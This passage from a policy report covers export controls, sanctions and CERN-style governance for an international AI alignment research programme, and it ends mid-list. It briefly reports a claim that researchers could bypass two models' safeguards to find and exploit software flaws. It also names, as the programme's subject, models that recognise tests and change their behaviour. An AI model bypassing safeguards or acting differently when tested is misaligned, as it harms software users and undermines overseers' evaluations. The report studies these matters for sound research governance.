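The cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone did. The standard was public, but outsiders could not verify that it was safe because it did not explain where P and Q came from. If its designers had derived the points from a published formula that left them no choice, anyone could have checked the points' origin.

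In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness in the standard. NIST immediately advised people to stop using the generator and invited public comments. In 2014 NIST announced that it was removing the generator, and an outside committee told NIST to rely less on the NSA and hire more cryptographers of its own. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper revealed that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q, which could have let the intruder read customers' traffic. A secret weakness is dangerous even for people who trust its maker, because someone else may learn to use it.

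A joint alignment project can apply this to its own random choices. When the institutes in the example programme choose which 100 of their 500 scenarios to publish, they could agree beforehand on a formula that makes the selection from the next national lottery draw. Outsiders could then see that nobody had picked the scenarios to make the results look better.

### The American rule on model weights

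In January 2025 the US government tried to control AI models directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. It covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporting them to any country required a licence, except for companies that met certain conditions and were based in the United States or 18 partner countries. The bureau feared that thieves could copy the weights and send them "anywhere in the world instantaneously".

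The rule did not apply to open-weight models. It also put no new limits on using closed-weight models over the internet, so a foreign scientist could have queried one without a licence.

The rule never took practical effect because the new administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. A year later, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, confirmed that the rule was still formally in place. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule on the matter to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March.

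The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the framework in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that entry 4E091 has been removed. So for eighteen months, a cautious lawyer could have told a research institute that the rule was legally in force, while BIS was telling everyone that it did not matter.

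The November rule focuses on computing power instead. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to organisations based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined capacity. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them.

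### The order of June 2026

The government had meanwhile shown that it could restrict a model without listing it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement covered even its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly block only foreign users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

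The government was worried about hacking. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another company had told officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but the government hadn't given it any written details to respond to.

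The letter broke with earlier practice in two ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. And BIS had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS had no such power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's authority.

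Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked for an explanation in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the legally required consultation process, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. If other models did, the order would have taken the models it covered away from foreign researchers and done little to stop attackers.

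On 26 June the department let some trusted American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign staff, use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted all the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models. The department can reimpose the order if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises.

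Supporters of such orders can point out that new listings take months, while a dangerous ability may appear suddenly. But researchers can plan around a published threshold, even a strict one, whereas nobody outside the government could have predicted this order.

It is unclear how far Bernstein's argument that source code is speech would protect AI research from export controls. Alignment researchers write code and papers to explain ideas to one another, as Bernstein did. But people don't read billions of model weights to learn one another's ideas, so a court might well treat the weights as a machine rather than as speech.

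### The rules in Europe and China

The European Union's main export control law is its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021. The list of controlled items, which the European Commission updated in 2025, has no entry for AI model weights. E-mailing listed technology out of the EU counts as an export, and so does putting it on a server for people outside the EU to download. Technical help with a listed item can also require a licence, for instance if the provider knows that the recipient will use it for weapons of mass destruction.

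The regulation exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research". It defines such research as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective", so the exemption is narrower than the American one. A theory of how models represent their situation might qualify, but a procedure for catching models that cheat on tests probably would not. European alignment researchers are therefore safer relying on publication, or on their technology not being on the control list.

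China has two sets of rules on exports. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers military and dual-use items and, like American law, can treat handing a controlled item to a foreigner as an export. A separate catalogue lists technologies that organisations need permission to export. In 2020 the government added several AI technologies to it, including speech recognition, personalised recommendation and "interactive understanding", a term vague enough that it might cover some training methods for language models. To export a restricted technology, an organisation must get preliminary approval before serious negotiations, and then a licence for the contract.

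### Which alignment outputs the rules cover

The table gives the usual position under American rules in December 2026.

| Output | Usual position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, methods papers and code | Outside the rules if published or meant for publication | A promise to a sponsor or government not to publish |
| Secret training methods and ordinary test questions | Subject to the rules, but usually unlisted | A new listing, or a prohibited recipient |
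| Test questions on weapons | May contain listed technology | Publication, if it is lawful |
| Tests of hacking skill | Depends on the contents, since the list covers some tools for breaking into computers | Removing those tools |
| Open weights | Outside the rules | New legislation |
| Guarded weights | Subject to the rules, but no longer listed | An order to the developer |
| Answers from a guarded model over the internet | Not an export, according to the older BIS opinions | An order like the one of June 2026 |

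A team writing test questions about nuclear weapons could also produce a secret by accident. The National Research Council explains that American law treats information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is an academic with no government funding. A court once temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had used public sources.

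Because the exclusion depends on publication, a researcher may need a licence to e-mail an unpublished, listed program to one colleague in Beijing, but usually does not need one to post it publicly. This makes some sense as a way to protect open science, but it makes export control a poor defence against misuse, since criminals can also read what is published. A project that wants to prevent misuse has to decide for itself what to withhold, and then check whether it needs licences to share that material privately.

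### Licences in the example programme

Suppose the company and one of the institutes are American, the second institute is Dutch and the third is Chinese. Most of the programme's products would not need a licence, but each partner could at some point need one.

| Partner | It would need a licence before it ... |
|---|---|
| American company | lets foreigners use its model while an order like the one of June 2026 is in force |
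| American institute | shares listed material that it does not intend to publish with the Chinese institute, or with Chinese staff of its own |
| Dutch institute | sends listed, unpublished material outside the EU (a general authorisation covers most exports to the United States, but none to China) |
| Chinese institute | exports a technology in the restricted catalogue, with preliminary approval before serious negotiations |

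The Chinese institute's lawyers should therefore check whether any part of its method counts as "interactive understanding" before the partners sign anything. If they decide that part of it does, the institute should apply for approval or leave that part out of the project.

The methods paper and code stay outside export controls as long as the partners remain free to publish them. The review panel's 30 days to object could be a problem, because the American regulations allow temporary delays to protect patents and sponsors' confidential information but do not list security reviews. The institutes could ask BIS for a written opinion, or let authors publish before the 30 days end. The American institute might also lose its exclusion if the contract let the company remove more than its own confidential information.

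The 400 secret scenarios fall outside the exclusions because the institutes don't intend to publish them soon. Since they concern ordinary office work, no control list should cover them, and the American institute can send them to both partners after checking that neither is a prohibited recipient. If the programme later added scenarios about hacking, each institute would have to check its own before sharing them, which it could do during the security check it already makes at home.

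If the institutes publish the flawed model's weights, anyone is allowed to have them. The Chinese institute may want to train copies on rented chips outside China. 64 H100s would count as about 1 million on the scale in the November rule, a twelfth of the limit. But the limit appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so the institute should ask the operator how close those customers already are to it.

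The records from the guarded model depend most on decisions that the partners cannot control. Under the older BIS opinions, all three institutes could query the model over the internet without a licence. Under an order like the one of June 2026, the company would need a licence to give access to the Dutch and Chinese institutes and to any foreign staff at the American one. If it switched the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did, even the American citizens would lose access.

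The institutes should therefore collect the records early and run every scenario in one batch, so that an order halfway through does not leave them with answers to the test versions but not the ordinary ones. They should also run the same scenarios on an open-weight model. Those results would not show how the company's guarded model behaves, but all three institutes could keep working on them whatever happened to that model.

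## Founding rules on publication and membership, and the case of CERN

The partners in a joint project cannot change their countries' export laws, but they can agree on what the project studies, what it must publish, and how members join and leave. Twelve European states did this in 1953, when they signed the treaty that founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

### The military clause and the duty to publish

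Under Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements", and its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". The article also limits CERN to a short list of activities, which does not include nuclear reactors. The main ones are building and running particle accelerators (machines that speed up particles so that physicists can study their collisions), studying cosmic rays and training researchers.

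European physicists wanted to build a large accelerator that no single country could afford, and to stop their colleagues from leaving for the United States. But many people associated nuclear research with the atomic bomb. The organisers dropped early ideas of including a reactor in the joint laboratory because reactors were too close to national energy and weapons programmes. More countries could join a civilian laboratory that published its work. West Germany took part although the Allies still restricted its nuclear research, and neutral Switzerland became the host. Geneva's communists campaigned against the laboratory, but in June 1953 the canton's voters backed it by 16,539 to 7,332.

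Governments risked little by promising to publish because CERN's subject was so narrow. Papers on high-energy particles did not reveal reactor or weapon designs. The Convention also lets member states withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. The duty to publish applies to CERN's own findings, not to those of national laboratories.

CERN applies the military clause to its partners too. John Ellis, a physicist who contributed to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025), recalls visiting a research group abroad with CERN's director-general. The talks went well until the hosts mentioned their work on military lasers, and the meeting ended early. CERN turned down another institute because it worked on ballistic missiles. Some partners do both military and civilian research, but fences divide their campuses, and only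 the people on the civilian side may work with CERN. Ellis admits that CERN can hardly monitor each of its roughly 12,000 visiting researchers.

### Checking results from a unique machine

No other laboratory can repeat CERN's main experiments, because none has a collider comparable to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide. CERN therefore has two large general-purpose detectors on the ring, ATLAS and CMS, run by separate collaborations of up to 3,000 scientists each. The detectors have different magnets, and the teams use different software to reconstruct each collision. Each team wants to be first and has good reason to look for mistakes in the other's results.

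The collaborations also check their own work before outsiders see it. A team looking for a new particle designs its analysis using simulated collisions and real collisions where the particle should not appear. Reviewers from elsewhere in the collaboration question each step. The team looks at the data that could contain the particle only after it has fixed its choices. Physicists call this blind analysis, and it stops people from adjusting their methods, perhaps without noticing, until they find what they hoped for. All the members can then comment on the draft paper before it goes to a journal.

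In July 2012 both collaborations announced a new particle about 130 times as heavy as a proton, which turned out to be the Higgs boson. Each had reached, or nearly reached, the field's usual threshold of five standard deviations. Without a new particle, a signal at least that strong would appear by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

Agreement between the ATLAS and CMS teams means less when the evidence is weak. In December 2015 both teams saw slightly more pairs of photons than expected at the same energy, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle. By August 2016 the teams had several times as much data and the excess had disappeared. They also share the beams and some simulation software, so an error in the beams or the software could mislead both teams.

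### What outsiders receive, and when

CERN requires its authors to make their papers free to read. Data come out more slowly. In December 2020 the four main LHC collaborations unanimously endorsed a common policy, as CERN (2020) announced. The policy document, CERN (2020), divides the material into four levels:

1. Published results, with extra data that help others to reinterpret them.
2. Simplified data for teaching.
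3. Reconstructed data, which physicists use for research, with the software and simulations needed to analyse them.
4. Raw data from the detectors.

Each collaboration aims to start releasing its research data within five years of the end of each run, and to release all the data by the time the collaboration closes. It may hold data back while its members are still analysing them. The raw data are so large and complex that even members rarely use them directly, and the collaborations release at most small samples of them.

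Each experiment sets its own timetable for releasing data. The ATLAS figures below come from the experiment's *CERN Open Data Policy*, the CMS figures from Carrera's *LHC experiments and their Open Data* (2021), and the figures for LHCb, a smaller detector, from Sarpis (2024).

| Experiment | First large release of research data | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 25% five years after a run ends | When the collaboration closes |
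| CMS | 50% after six years (no more than 20% if more data taking is planned) | Within ten years |
| LHCb | 50% five years after a run ends | Ten years after a run ends |

The delay was a compromise. Boyd (2023), in *Designing and implementing the LHC Open Data policy at CERN*, explains that scientists who had spent years building the detectors did not want to lose "ownership" of the data. Managers feared that people would stop helping to run an experiment if they could analyse its data without helping. Others worried that outsiders would make spurious claims. CMS had started releasing data before the common policy, and by late 2023 outsiders and members had used the released data in 80 papers.

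Outsiders can therefore test much of the analysis, but only years later and without the experience of the people who built the detector. Until then, they rely mainly on the rivalry between ATLAS and CMS.

### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 the OPERA team announced a result that contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity. CERN was sending a beam of neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, to OPERA's detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, about 730 kilometres away. Light would cover the distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. The neutrinos seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, which would make them faster than light by about one part in 40,000. The team put its uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds. It had looked for a mistake for months and found none, so it published the measurement and asked other physicists to examine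 it, though some members refused to sign the paper.

Critics soon raised many objections, including that CERN's pulses of particles, at about 10 microseconds, were too long to time a neutrino reliably. CERN then sent much shorter pulses, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose much of their energy on the way. ICARUS, another experiment in the same underground laboratory, found no such loss.

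In February 2012 OPERA reported two faults in its timing equipment. A loose fibre-optic cable had delayed the signal that set the detector's clock, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 73 nanoseconds early. A clock that ran slightly fast had partly offset this by making them seem about 15 nanoseconds late. Together the faults explained almost exactly the effect the team had seen.

Other physicists could test this explanation. Cosmic-ray particles sometimes cross both OPERA and a neighbouring detector, LVD, and old records of these crossings showed that OPERA's clock had been off by about 73 nanoseconds since 2008. ICARUS then timed seven neutrinos from CERN with its own equipment and found that they travelled at the speed of light, within an error of about 10 nanoseconds. That May, measurements from four detectors at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, gave the same result.

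Only OPERA's own members could have found the loose cable, but outside scrutiny gave them strong reasons to keep looking and showed that they had found the right fault. Even so, the claim stood for about five months, longer than the ZETA fusion claim of 1958. OPERA's two leaders resigned in March 2012 after many of their colleagues voted against them, which may discourage other teams from publishing a strange result and asking for help.

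### The break with Russia

Russia was never a member of CERN, but its scientists had worked there for decades under cooperation agreements. According to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes took part before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

On 8 March 2022 the CERN Council, in which each member state has one vote, suspended Russia's observer status and banned new collaborations with Russia. Later that month it stopped admitting new people from Russian and Belarusian institutes. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) records that in June the Council cited the military clause and declared that it intended to end the agreement with Russia when its five-year term expired.

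The war also led to a dispute over author lists, because some scientists did not want to be listed alongside institutes that had supported the invasion. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), a report from a group that opposes such sanctions, recounts how the large CERN experiments put their publications on hold but still posted results online without author lists. In February 2023 the teams agreed to print the Russian and Belarusian scientists' names and to replace their institutes with the phrase "affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". Journals received the full details privately.

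In December 2023 the Council made its final decision to end cooperation with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). The decision applied to institutes, so Russian scientists with jobs elsewhere could stay. Chemistry World reported that by late 2024 fewer than 500 users still belonged to Russian institutes, and most did not live near CERN. Physics Today reported that about 90 found posts in Europe or the United States, and that roughly 100 doctoral students could use CERN's data for another year to finish their theses. CERN and its partners had to replace Russian contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year, plus equipment worth 50 million.

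CERN kept one large link with Russia, through the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna. The institute is formally an international organisation and has its own agreement with CERN. The Council does not publish its votes, but according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), 13 of the 23 member states voted in June 2024 to end that agreement. Ending it required two-thirds of all members, or 16 votes. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* found that many countries had abstained and only Hungary had clearly opposed the motion. The motion would have passed easily under the Convention's ordinary rule, which requires a simple majority of the states that vote.

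The vote on Russia was probably also close. Meduza names six countries that reportedly abstained, which leaves at most 17 votes in favour.

The Dubna agreement now runs until January 2030. *La recherche scientifique comme arme dans la guerre hybride* (Berger-Hryn’ova, 2026) reports that 320 Dubna scientists were working with CERN in May 2026. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the March 2022 limits still apply to them. They can continue existing projects but cannot start new joint ones or bring in new colleagues.

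### Whether CERN was right

Supporters of the break note that Russian institutes publicly backed the war. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, told Physics Today that this was "a hot war", unlike the Cold War. Many supporters also want CERN to cut ties with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna. *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe* (Hryn'ova, 2026), by the Ukrainian-born ATLAS physicist who counted the Dubna scientists, makes the fullest case. It uses public records to show that the institute shares training and research projects with local arms companies. Factories in the town make cruise missiles, including the type that hit a children's hospital in Kyiv in July 2024. The institute did not comment for Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research ‘deeply embedded’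 in Russia’s military efforts*.

Ukraine imposed sanctions on the Dubna institute in August 2025, but the institute's partners have not, according to United24 Media's *Russian Missile-Tied Institute Faces Scrutiny After Sponsoring Physics Conference in Brazil*. In autumn 2026 a Russian drone hit the headquarters of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences and killed two of its staff. The next day the academy called on scientists everywhere not to resume ties with Russian institutions while the war lasts, according to LB.ua's *Відправити в бан. Як змусити російську науку платити за війну* (2026).

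Jung (2024), in *Science needs cooperation, not exclusion*, argues that the sanctions have not helped to stop the war. Many Russian physicists signed petitions against the invasion, and some of them have lost their place at CERN. Altmann and colleagues add that CERN had excluded a country only once before, when it barred Serbia and Montenegro in 1993 to comply with a United Nations Security Council decision. They fear that some of the scientists who had to leave will turn to military research. The break also appears to have pleased Russian isolationists. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs Russia's Kurchatov Institute and has influence with Vladimir Putin, called it "a gift" because it brought scientists home.

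Hardly any sanction would pass Jung's test, since few could stop a war by themselves. It is fairer to ask what help the break withheld. Anyone in Russia can still read CERN's results, but the break withheld training, contacts and experience with advanced equipment, which Hryn'ova argues Dubna passes on to arms makers. If that is right, the link CERN kept with Dubna is more dangerous than the one it cut. The Council's limits reduce the danger, but they fall hardest on young scientists, who had no say in the war.

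CERN kept publishing throughout the dispute, and outsiders could check its results as well as before. It passes the test of participation only in part. It still hosts scientists from states hostile to each other, such as India and Pakistan, but scientists at most Russian institutes can no longer take part. By contrast, Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia is still a member of ITER.

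### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

Many people have called for a "CERN for AI", but they disagree about how open it should be. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI datasets and models, petitioned for a publicly funded computing centre with about 100,000 AI chips. The centre would train large models and release them openly so that researchers everywhere could study their safety.

The same year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed almost the opposite, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be highly secure and open only to staff chosen by its member states. It would be the only body permitted to develop the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

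Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested a narrower "AI Safety Project", modelled on CERN and ITER. It would give safety researchers plenty of computing power and access to companies' advanced models, but would not compete to build such models. They warned that companies might refuse access for security reasons, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

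These proposals depend to different degrees on four things that were true of CERN.

**CERN's results had no near-term military use.** Keeping physics research separate from weapons still took some care, since around 1950 American scientists worked on an accelerator meant to produce material for bombs. But findings such as the mass of the Higgs boson are no use in attacking a country. Advanced AI models can find flaws in software, so a laboratory that built them and kept CERN's promise to publish everything would also help attackers. The American order of June 2026 on two of Anthropic's models shows how quickly a government may step in.

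CERN can publish all its papers without giving readers a collider, but releasing a model's weights gives the whole instrument to anyone who downloads them. LAION's proposal does not adequately address this problem for dangerous models, although its openness would suit weaker ones.

CERN did not compete with companies because none sold what it studied, such as the Higgs boson. It therefore had no trade secrets to protect and no commercial rival that could overtake it. In AI, companies already have the best models and more money for computing than any public laboratory. The Consortium would ban them from competing, but every major power would have to agree to the ban and trust the others to obey it.

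Publishing CERN's results did not change how protons collide, but publishing test questions for AI models can affect the next model, because the questions can leak into its training data.

CERN is therefore a poor comparison for a laboratory that builds the most advanced models. It is a much better one for a laboratory that studies how existing models behave, provided the laboratory does not study dangerous abilities and keeps some test questions unpublished. Such a laboratory would still need access to companies' models. A treaty between governments cannot guarantee that access unless the governments also pass laws requiring it.

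### Founding clauses for the example programme

The three institutes need far less than a treaty. They could begin with these six clauses:

1. **Subject.** The programme studies whether AI models recognise tests and change their behaviour. It does not try to make models more capable, and it does no work for armed forces or intelligence agencies.
2. **Publication.** The institutes publish their methods, code and results within six months of completing them. If they withhold an item, they announce that it exists, explain what harm publication could do, and set a date within a year to reconsider.
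3. **Checking.** Before the programme publishes a main finding, a second institute repeats the analysis with its own code. Both institutes fix their methods before they see the models' answers.
4. **Members' secrets.** No institute has to share information that its government or a company restricts. No finding published in the programme's name may depend on information that one of the institutes cannot see.
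5. **Staff.** People who work on the programme take no instructions from governments about its findings, and do no military research at the same time.
6. **Membership.** A new institute may join if all the existing ones agree.

The subject clause follows CERN in listing what the project may do. The publication clause resembles the one in the ITER Agreement (reproduced in the legal database Garant). ITER must publish its results "after a reasonable period of time", so that members can first protect their inventions. A fixed time limit is safer, because three governments could disagree for years about what is reasonable.

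The clause on members' secrets is stricter than CERN's. If the company showed its model's written reasoning only to the two allied institutes, the institutes could publish a paper about it in their own names but not in the programme's name. Even the checking clause has a gap, because both teams would study the same guarded model through the same company, much as ATLAS and CMS share a beam.

Exit is the hardest clause to write for three members. Two-thirds of three is two, so under CERN's voting rule the allied institutes could expel the Chinese one whenever they liked. A unanimous vote of the other members would be no better, because it would take the same two votes. The clause therefore has to limit the reasons for exclusion. It could say:

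- An institute may leave after giving six months' notice.
- The others may suspend an institute only if the law forbids them to work with it, or if both outside scientists on the review panel find that it has broken a founding clause.
- Everyone keeps the material they have already received, unless the law forbids it.
- Authors keep their names and their institutes' names on any paper to which they contributed.
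- Doctoral students keep their access for a year, if the law allows.
- Each institute pays its share of the running costs a year in advance.

If the founders required a decision by the UN Security Council, as in 1993, before excluding anyone over a war, the rule would never apply to two of the three countries, because China and the United States can both veto such decisions. It is more realistic to accept that a government may force its own institute to stop, and to agree on what happens to the people, papers and data if that happens.

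An institute that leaves will also take the 400 secret scenarios with it. The others should stop using them for new tests, publish them so outsiders can check the old results, and write replacements. If the company leaves, it can cut off access to its model, but its contract should let the institutes keep the records they collected and publish the scores.

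## Deciding who may take part under sanctions and partner checks

A founding agreement can be open to scientists from rival states, but each partner must still check whether its own country's laws allow it to work with the others. If the laws allow it, the partner must also judge whether the work is wise. People easily confuse the two questions. In March 2026 the organisers of a leading AI conference barred far more researchers than American law required, and China's scientific societies retaliated before the organisers corrected the mistake.

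### What each list forbids

The United States keeps several lists of foreign people and organisations, each with different consequences. Hundreds of Chinese universities and companies are on at least one, as The Standard reports.

| List or check | Who runs it | What it forbids | Does it stop an open joint paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) | Almost all dealings, including services | Possibly |
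| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex list | OFAC | Trading in the company's shares and other securities | No |
| Entity List | Bureau of Industry and Security | Sending it goods, software or technology under US export rules without a licence | No |
| Chinese military companies list | Defense Department | Defense Department contracts with the company | No |
| Research-security check | A funder, university or institute | Nothing by itself, but the funder may refuse money or set conditions | Depends on the funder |

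Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, is on the Entity List and the securities list but not on the SDN list. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence was added to the Entity List in March 2025, a year after it helped host a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety. Americans can still write open papers with the academy's staff, but may need a licence to send them software not intended for publication.

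The SDN list is much stricter. OFAC freezes the assets of everyone on it, and Americans may not do business with them. The same rules apply to any company at least half owned by listed parties, even if it is not on the list, so searching the list for a company's name is not enough.

Most people who might misuse research are not on any list, so research-security checks look at a partner's funding, employers and military ties. American funding agencies ask applicants to disclose foreign grants and posts. A 2022 law bars the agencies from funding members of certain foreign recruitment programmes, such as Chinese ones that require scientists to hide their membership. These checks call for judgement, so two careful universities can decide differently about the same person.

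### The NeurIPS dispute, 23 to 27 March 2026

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most important meetings in AI, received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A foundation registered in California runs NeurIPS, so American sanctions law applies even when the conference meets in Sydney, as it does in 2026.

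On Monday 23 March the foundation published its handbook for the 2026 conference. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026) quotes the original wording. According to the handbook, American law prohibits providing "services", including peer review, editing and publishing, to people who represent sanctioned institutions, so NeurIPS could not accept their papers. The handbook linked to an OFAC search tool that covers several lists at once. Anyone who looked up Huawei there would find it and conclude that its researchers were banned, although OFAC restricts only trade in Huawei's securities.

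On Wednesday the China Computer Federation (CCF) urged all computer scientists in China to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. It also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its directory of recommended conferences, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Chinese universities use the directory when they decide on promotions.

On Thursday, the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, also accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life, according to Tang (2026), *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. Individual researchers acted too. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) names two Tencent researchers who declined senior roles at the conference. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws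 confusion, apology* reports that Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a listed institution, refused to review papers.

On Friday 27 March, CAST stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said that applicants to its programmes could no longer submit papers from that conference as their representative work. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS announced soon afterwards that it had published the restriction by mistake. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond what the law required.

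NeurIPS narrowed its rule but still refuses papers from SDNs and from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". It considers everyone else's papers, according to its *Institutional Eligibility* page, which does not define "affiliated". The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, as does NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026).

The Chinese penalties outlasted the rule that provoked them. In April The Wire China reported that CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assessed scientists' work. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) gave 6 May as the submission deadline. A Chinese scientist who had helped run reviewing in earlier years told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared that a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

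### What the law required

The ban on companies such as Huawei had no legal basis, so NeurIPS could drop it without breaking any law. It is less clear whether the law requires even the narrower rule. No court has decided whether peer review is a "service" under the sanctions, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*. American law exempts information and informational materials from these sanctions, but the exemption may cover only finished work, and reviewers help authors improve unfinished papers.

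OFAC has relaxed its position in similar cases. In 2004 it reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo, including Iran and Cuba. In a 2024 settlement it accepted that, under narrow conditions, letting a sanctioned person speak at a public conference is not a prohibited service. Neither decision settles the matter, because the first concerned whole countries rather than SDNs and the second is limited to those conditions. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born neuroscientist in London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have let authors know whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

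Chinese pressure probably hastened the correction. NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025 and could not easily replace them if many left. But researchers outside China also objected, and a miscommunication with lawyers could plausibly explain the bad link.

### The IEEE and Huawei, 2019

The IEEE, the engineering society that held the 1977 cryptography symposium, had a similar dispute in 2019. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List that May, the IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers for its journals, though they could still submit papers and attend conferences. Presumably its lawyers were worried because reviewers see technical material before it is public.

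Chinese scientists protested, and the CCF reacted much as it would in 2026. In early June the IEEE lifted the limits after the Commerce Department clarified that export controls did not restrict peer review.

The IEEE got its answer from the department that enforces the rule, whereas NeurIPS only changed its own reading of the law. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* therefore describes the 2026 solution as more fragile. That is true of the remaining rule on SDNs, on which OFAC could take a stricter or more lenient position. It is less true of Huawei, because the government would have to impose a new sanction to turn a limit on share trading into a ban on reviewing papers.

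### What happened to the December conference

NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller meetings in Paris and Atlanta. No count of its papers by country seems to be public yet. Any such count will be hard to compare with 2025, because estimates for that year disagree. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland Chinese institutions at 12% to 15% of accepted papers, while an analysis cited by The Wire China found that China had overtaken the United States.

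Chinese institutions still take part in the conference. Staff of Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group helped organise it, and one of the 13 invited speakers is Tie-Yan Liu of the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he is the first person employed by a university or research institute in mainland China to give an invited talk of their own at the main venue.

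IJCAI, a general AI conference, offers a rough comparison. The CCF had lowered its rating of the conference from A to B, which should have made a paper there less useful for promotion. Chinese authors still submitted more than 4,000 papers to IJCAI 2026, over 60% of the total, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*. But a lower rating is milder than a call for a boycott, so this doesn't show that Chinese authors ignored the call to boycott NeurIPS.

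Many of those authors could not attend IJCAI in Bremen. One of its programme chairs told Leiphone that German visa officers in Guangzhou had turned down many applicants. A conference with a fair admission rule can therefore still lose participants to visa refusals.

### What partner checks are meant to stop

Governments screen research partners because some people do steal research, and others take part under false pretences.

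- J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, went to prison after a jury convicted him in 2008 of export offences. He had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with controlled data from an Air Force project on drones.
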